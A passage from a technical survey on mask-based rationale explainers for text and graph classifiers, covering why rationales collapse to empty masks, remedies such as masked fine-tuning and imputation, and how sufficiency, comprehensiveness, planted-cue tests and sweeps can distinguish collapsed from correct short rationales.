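Masked fine-tuning addresses the confident but meaningless outputs that models often give on fragments, but it doesn't remove the default class. If 90% of the training texts are negative, a well-trained model should give "negative" a probability of about 0.90 on a blank text. A review predicted negative at 0.97 then has a blank divergence of only 0.07, and at w = 0.05 its best rationale can have at most one token. The explainer also needs masks of zeros and ones, because a blend of 30% "superb" and 70% mask token is unlike any input used in the fine-tuning.

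The main objection to fine-tuning is that it produces a different model, so the explanation no longer describes the original. Madsen and colleagues reply that the fine-tuned model is the one to deploy, so researchers test the same model that users rely on. They contrast this with methods that retrain a separate model on masked data and measure that model instead.

This reply works for developers who can choose the training method before deployment. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a decision a model has already made. Equal accuracy doesn't show that an explanation of one model applies to another, because two models can reach the same answers using different words. Hase and colleagues found that training on masked inputs greatly changed a model's confidence on small subsets of the input in SNLI, which is a reason to expect such differences.

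As a compromise, RAW-Explainer leaves the original graph model unchanged and trains a second one, the evaluator, on graphs with missing edges, removing distant edges more often. The evaluator guides the mask, and the original model scores the finished explanation. A simpler evaluator, trained on graphs with edges missing uniformly at random, kept more of its accuracy than the original model when researchers removed random edges. But the mask depends partly on what the evaluator learned, and RAW-Explainer trains it to recover the true answer instead of the original model's prediction.

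### Filling hidden features with sampled values

Imputation fills in the hidden features with plausible values and leaves the model unchanged. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework called LEX, in which a selector draws a mask, a generative model samples several sets of values for the hidden features, and the classifier's outputs are averaged over those samples. LEX can also be used post hoc.

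Averaging over replacement values prevents a single fixed value from producing the original answer by itself. In the earlier example, a frozen model added two features that were each 0 or 1, and replacing hidden features with zero made a blank rationale look perfect for the input (0, 0). If each hidden feature is instead replaced with 0 or 1 with equal probability, a blank rationale gives a sum of 0 only a quarter of the time. The sum is always 0 only when both features are shown.

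Senetaire and colleagues tested imputation where they knew which features could matter. In one task, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, and the label depended only on the digit. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, it chose fewer from the clothing picture if the unselected pixels were replaced with sampled values rather than a constant. On photographs of faces labelled as smiling or not, the two approaches performed similarly.

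These experiments trained the selector and classifier jointly and fixed the share of features to keep. They support imputation as a way to select better features, but they do not test whether it prevents blank masks in a post hoc explainer.

Imputation has further problems with text. A language model could often guess "superb" from the rest of a positive review, so hiding the word would change the classifier's output little even if the classifier relied on it. Filled-in texts also did poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacement methods. Each mask requires several runs of the classifier as well as a model to generate the fillings.

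A stricter alternative is to test the worst filling instead of the average one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) includes a "robust" option that holds the selected features fixed and makes small adversarial changes to the others. A blank rationale holds nothing fixed, so it passes only if the prediction stays the same under an attack on the whole input. If the allowed changes are too small to change the prediction, a blank rationale still passes. The paper uses this option to train a self-explaining model, so using it with a frozen model would need separate testing.

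### Comparing the remedies

The remedies address different causes of collapse, so adding one that targets the wrong cause may only make training more expensive.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | penalty outweighs real gains | blank inputs that keep the prediction | longer rationales |
| Open starting mask | gates close too early | cases where blank is the true optimum | more optimisation steps |
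| Fidelity limit for each input | penalty outweighs real gains | blank inputs that keep the prediction | multipliers that are harder to train |
| Minimum or exact length | empty output from any cause | wrong tokens of the right number | someone must choose the length |
| Shared explainer and replacement vector | replacement tailored to one input | the most common class as default | a training set, and errors on unusual inputs |
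| Complement term | small gains, word interactions, uniform dimming, some default-class cases | very high penalties, hidden opposing evidence | about twice as many model runs, longer rationales |
| Smoothness term | none, though it reduces scattered selections | blank and full masks | another weight, which can itself cause collapse |
| Diversity term | the same blank mask for every input | blank masks for some inputs | another weight |
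| Masked fine-tuning | confident outputs on unfamiliar fragments | default class, high penalties | a different model, up to about twice the epochs |
| Sampled replacements | a fixed replacement that supplies the answer | default class, words that context reveals | several model runs per mask |

Combining remedies can still leave a common class with very short rationales. Suppose a model gives the review a 0.97 probability of being negative and gives blank texts 0.90. If the review contains no positive evidence, removing its negative words can lower the probability only to about 0.90. A complement term therefore adds at most 0.07 to the possible gain, for a total of 0.14, and at w = 0.05 the rationale can have at most two tokens. Allowing a longer rationale would require a lower penalty for that class, or a divergence based on log-odds, which would give more weight to the difference between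 0.90 and 0.97.

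## How can a collapsed rationale be told from a short, correct one?

A very short rationale can be correct, so length alone doesn't reveal a collapse. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learned to largely ignore a review's text when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". For such a model, those few tokens are the right rationale, however long the review is. Even an empty rationale can be right. In one collection of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlight personal attacks, so they highlight nothing in a harmless comment.

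The standard scores measure only indirectly whether the model relied on hidden tokens, and they are least reliable when the rationale is empty or nearly empty.

### What an empty rationale scores

Removing an empty rationale removes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is exactly zero. Its sufficiency is

p(x) − p(blank)

because the rationale and the blank input are the same thing. If the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.93 on a blank one, the sufficiency is 0.02, which looks excellent. It only means that the model's default class happens to match the prediction.

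*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* gives a real example from the Wikipedia comments. The annotators highlighted nothing in the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so the empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency on that paper's reversed scale, where 1 is best. Its comprehensiveness was 0.

The paper's remedy is to compare each score with the null difference, N = p(x) − p(blank). In terms of the definitions used so far, the normalised scores are

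normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

with both clipped to the range 0 to 1, and higher values better. An empty rationale now gets zero on both. On the Wikipedia comments, human rationales for harmless comments had looked more sufficient than those for attacks, even though they covered less than 5% of the text on average. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than a blank input.

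Normalising works poorly when N is small. If N is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the rationale's probability moves its normalised sufficiency from 0 to 0.5. If N is zero, the scores are undefined. The blank baseline also depends on the replacement value. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of zeros, but an explainer with a learned replacement vector needs a baseline made from that vector.

### Redundant evidence

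A correct short rationale can get the same raw scores as an empty one. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive verdict, and the rationale contains only "superb". These probabilities are invented:

| Rationale | Full text | Rationale only | Rationale removed | Blank | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, default class | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
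| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Normalised sufficiency distinguishes a collapsed rationale from a short, correct one, since it is 0 for the empty rationale and 0.96 for "superb". Comprehensiveness can't distinguish them, because "wonderful" still supports the prediction after "superb" is removed. The model may still have used both words.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much redundancy limits comprehensiveness scores. Its version of the score removes features one by one, most important first, and averages the drop in output over all the steps. One of its toy models adds 0.7 if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. With all four present, the best possible order gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, so no explanation can score above their average of 0.6, however accurate it is. If the model instead needs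 both features in each pair, the best order gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925.

Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling scores by each input's limits even when comparing models that differ only in their random seed. Finding the limits with a beam search took about a minute for a 100-token text on BERT. The rescaled score still tests only the order of the mask values, so it can't reveal a nearly blank mask.

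### Why the scores need a random baseline

Low sufficiency means little if random words score almost as well. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept 10% of the tokens in film reviews and ran a BERT classifier on them:

| Choice of tokens | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.01 |
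| Attention weights | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.38 |

Two of the three methods had worse sufficiency than random tokens, and only comprehensiveness clearly separated all three from chance. The paper reports the same random scores for a second dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Hsia and colleagues also raised both scores without improving any explanation. They added a detector that identifies whether an input is an ordinary text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. The modified model gives full confidence to rationales and none to the remainders. For attention-based rationales, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and rationales for ordinary texts stayed essentially the same. An ordinary frozen model has no such detector, but its scores still depend on how it responds to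 fragments.

### Reading sparsity and faithfulness together

A sparsity score measures how concentrated a mask is, but a faithfulness score is needed to show whether the part it concentrates on matters. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as papers that cite each other. It tests nine post hoc explanation methods on four network types and scores faithfulness, sparsity, correctness and plausibility separately.

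Their main faithfulness test keeps the features that the mask selects and replaces the rest with random values drawn from the dataset. The score is the share of trials in which the prediction stays the same. Sparsity is the entropy of the mask after its values are rescaled to add up to 1, so a lower number means a more concentrated mask. The results for one network on Cora, a set of linked scientific papers, include:

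| Method | Prediction preserved | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.89 | 1.99 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 2.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 2.41 |
| Empty explanation | 0.16 | – |

Gradient × input had about the same entropy as integrated gradients, but it preserved the prediction only as often as an empty explanation did, to two decimal places, in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. Without the empty baseline, a reader could mistake these masks for weak explanations that still contain some information.

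Rathee and colleagues recommend analysing faithfulness and sparsity together mainly because of the opposite failure, in which a mask preserves the prediction trivially by keeping everything. Their entropy measure can miss a collapse because it rescales the mask, which removes the overall level. A mask whose only nonzero value is 1 has an entropy of zero, and so does a mask whose only nonzero value is 0.01. A completely blank mask has no defined entropy. A user therefore also needs the total amount kept to detect a collapse.

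A normal length doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In the benchmark's film reviews, represented as graphs of words, GNNExplainer's explanations of one network averaged 168 words, close to the 165 in human rationales, but their sufficiency was 0.56 and their comprehensiveness was −0.01.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) examined what sufficiency measures when the rationales stay fixed. They used human rationales from six datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and finding names, and fine-tuned four small language models three times each. They then compared sufficiency with two signs that a rationale contains useful information: how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale's tokens, and whether training a classifier to direct its attention to those tokens improved its performance.

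Sufficiency did not correlate with how easily a model learned to find the rationale tokens. Its strongest correlation with the benefit of attention training was −0.49, for BERT, which was not statistically significant. For the same rationales, BERT also tended to have positive scores where ModernBERT, a newer model, had negative ones. Kamp and colleagues rename the score "contextual impact" because it depends on how the surrounding words affect the model as well as on the rationale.

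Their most surprising result was that the models classified texts with poor sufficiency more accurately. On the tasks where attention training helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the 10% with the best, and GPT-Neo's was 75 points higher. The gaps were only 9 points for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. The formula may explain part of this pattern. Their worked example scores the probability of the correct label, and if a model gives that label only 0.10 on the full text, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.10. High values, which indicate poor sufficiency, are therefore possible only where the model already favours the correct label. Scoring the predicted class, as post hoc work usually does, avoids this problem.

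The study did not test learned masks or sparsity penalties, so its results don't show how often explainers collapse. They do give a reason not to use one sufficiency threshold for every model.

### Do the shortest rationales help people most?

Many rationale systems favour short selections on the assumption that people find them easier to understand. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with LimitedInk, a jointly trained rationaliser that extracts a chosen share of the text. For 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly, they compared rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each review with random selections of the same lengths and with similarly continuous phrases.

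In total, 110 crowd workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each. They saw only the selected words, guessed whether the full review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. Nobody saw the same review twice, and ellipses of random length hid how much text was missing.

At 10%, the workers were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% with random words. Longer rationales gave LimitedInk an advantage, as the F1 scores for each class show:

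| Share of text shown | Negative: LimitedInk | Negative: random | Positive: LimitedInk | Positive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The benefit of adding more text levelled off at around 40%. The evidence that the shortest rationales were worse than random words is weak, because the reported significance test compares which labels the workers chose, not how often they were right. It is safer to conclude that the 10% rationales gave no measurable help.

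This result concerns usefulness to people, which is separate from faithfulness. LimitedInk's predictor receives only the selected words, so a 10% rationale contains everything the predictor used, even if a person can't guess the sentiment from it. For a frozen model that relies on one rating or one odd word, lengthening the rationale to 40% might help a reader understand the review while misrepresenting what the model relies on. A user study therefore can't determine the correct rationale length for a post hoc explainer.

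### Planted cues

The simplest test of correctness inserts a special token into some texts and sets the label according to that token. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues use three kinds of cue. In one, a single token gives the label. In another, that token counts only if a second token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. Add texts with planted cues to a real dataset, making it 20% larger.
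2. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
3. Test both on texts that all contain cues. The first model should be almost always right and the second no better than chance.
4. Check whether the explanation method ranks the cue tokens highest for the first model.

The third step matters because a planted cue is a correct answer only if the model learned to use it. Here, the models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%.

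The methods' precision, the share of their top-ranked tokens that were cue tokens, varied widely:

| Model and cue | Gradient size | Gradient × input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one token, short reviews | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| BERT, token in context, long reviews | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, one token, short reviews | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, token in context, long reviews | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

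Gradient × input worked perfectly for single-token cues on the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, but poorly for the same cues on BERT. A method that passes on one model may therefore fail on another. These experiments didn't include learned masks.

A one-token cue is a particularly weak test for collapse because the explainer can keep it, like the single cue in Example 1, under a penalty that makes it hide all 20 tokens of Example 2. A useful test therefore needs cues of several sizes, including some that the model can use only by combining many tokens. De Cao and colleagues' digit-counting task is one such test.

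A model may not use a cue added to otherwise normal data if it can get the same answer from the original features. Zhou and colleagues found that, in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both. They therefore reassign the labels before adding the cue. If each label has an even chance of flipping, the original text no longer predicts the label, and a model with near-perfect accuracy must be using the cue.

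The absence of a cue can also be evidence. If a watermark appears only on positive images, a model can call an image negative because it sees no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area where a cue could have appeared as part of the correct explanation. If a cue can appear anywhere in a text, there is no such fixed area, so an empty rationale may be the best that a mask of kept tokens can do.

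Zhou and colleagues also tested the rationalisers of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings, Aziz and Titov on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. With targets of 7% to 15% of the text, both systems selected the articles almost perfectly, except that at the 7% target the Bastings system tended to select the first few words of each review. Its accuracy still exceeded 97%, because one article among those words was enough to reveal the label.

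In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, and those in the other half were all changed to one randomly chosen article. Both systems still selected almost only articles, but some of these were useless, and the system trained with REINFORCE selected more of the useless ones. A short rationale can therefore be wrong even when it contains the right kind of word.

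Most planted cues determine the label completely, but real models often rely on a feature only partly. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images and trains a separate classifier at each rate. The drop in accuracy when the block is absent shows how much each classifier relies on it, and a good explanation should track that reliance.

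Passing such tests shows that an explainer can recover one kind of cue from one kind of model. Passing doesn't verify any rationale for the original frozen model, which was never trained on the planted data. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models known to use certain features before analysing the real one. For a mask-based explainer, the dry run could also rule out penalty weights that hide evidence the model is known to use.

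### A checking procedure

For the real model, a user has to combine several imperfect checks. The constructed example below has a known answer, so it shows which kinds of collapse each check can detect.

A frozen classifier starts with log-odds of −2 for "positive" on a blank input, and each visible word adds a fixed amount. It receives four reviews of 20 words each. The explainer measures divergence as the change in the predicted class's probability and uses a penalty of 0.06 per word. Its software always displays at least the highest-scoring word, so all four rationales are one word long:

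| Review | Words the model uses | Prediction | Full text | Blank | Displayed word only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "superb" (+5) | positive | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| B | all 20 (+0.25 each) | positive | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| C | "dull" (−3), "charming" (+2) | negative | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| D | none | negative | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

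The displayed word is "superb" in A, an arbitrary word in B, and "the" in C and D. Only A has a correct one-word rationale. The rationales in B and C have collapsed, and the correct rationale for D is empty.

**Scoring the blank input** can expose a collapsed rationale. In A, the displayed word recovers the whole gap between the blank and full inputs. In B, the displayed word recovers only about 3%, which exposes the collapse. In C, the blank input gets the same sufficiency score as the rationale, 0.07, so this apparently good score doesn't support the rationale. Berman and colleagues go further and require a nearly uniform output on a blank sequence. Their DNA classifier failed this requirement at first because it averages over all token positions, so they applied the mask a second time just before the averaging.

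**A rationale can be compared with random masks of equal size.** *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise equalises the number of tokens before comparing types of explanation. In A, none of the other 19 words raises the probability above 0.12. In B, any word does as well as the displayed one, and in C, 17 of the other 19 words do.

This still doesn't separate C from D. Hiding a random half of the words does, because in C the probability of "negative" can be 0.50, 0.88, 0.95 or 0.99, depending on which of the two important words remain, while in D it is always 0.88. With a real model, some of this variation could arise because the model is unfamiliar with fragments, so it also helps to delete single words from the full text. Deleting "dull" from C lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50.

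**Sweep the penalty weight and plot fidelity against length.** The best masks, before the software adds a word, are:

| Penalty per word | A: words kept, divergence | B: words kept, divergence | C: words kept, divergence | D: words kept, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 0.00 | 20, 0.00 | 2, 0.00 | 0, 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 1, 0.00 | 17, 0.05 | 2, 0.00 | 0, 0.00 |
| 0.04 | 1, 0.00 | 14, 0.13 | 0, 0.07 | 0, 0.00 |
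| 0.06 | 1, 0.00 | 0, 0.83 | 0, 0.07 | 0, 0.00 |

A's rationale is the same at every weight. B's drops from 14 words to none, and C's from two to none, so their lengths at a weight of 0.06 reflect the penalty. A stable length doesn't prove that a rationale is correct, since a redundant word could stay hidden at every positive weight.

**Repeating the optimisation with different seeds and starting masks can help identify a collapsed rationale.** At a penalty of 0.04, the best mask for B keeps 14 words, but revealing the first word from a blank mask lowers the divergence by only 0.03. An optimiser that starts with closed gates can therefore return an empty mask, while one that starts with open gates returns 14 words. Large differences in length between runs, like those in HardKuma, point to a training problem. Agreement between runs is less informative, because at a penalty of 0.06 every successful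 run would return the same empty mask for B.

**Rounding a soft mask and scoring it again shows whether the prediction depends on partly masked words.** Suppose another explainer gives one word of B a mask value of 1 and the other 19 words 0.45, and each word's effect scales in proportion to its mask value. The classifier still predicts "positive", with a probability of 0.60. After rounding, only one word remains and the probability falls to 0.15, so the 19 partly masked words had been supplying most of the evidence.

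After rounding, Berman and colleagues also checked whether the gaps themselves affected the result. They cut out each visible stretch of DNA, classified it separately and averaged the outputs. Accuracy for the broadest taxonomic level was 69.98%, compared with 76.42% when the stretches stayed in place with gaps between them. Most of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on the gaps, although classifying the stretches separately also removed any interaction between them.

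**A histogram of mask lengths shows empty masks that the mean can hide.** At a penalty of 0.04, the four masks keep 1, 14, 0 and 0 words. The mean is 3.75 words, or 19% of the text, which looks like an ordinary rationale length even though half the masks are empty. The histogram shows the empty masks only if it counts words before the software adds any. Splitting it by predicted class shows that both empty masks belong to negative reviews, the model's default class. One has collapsed and the other is correct, so each empty mask still needs the deletion test.
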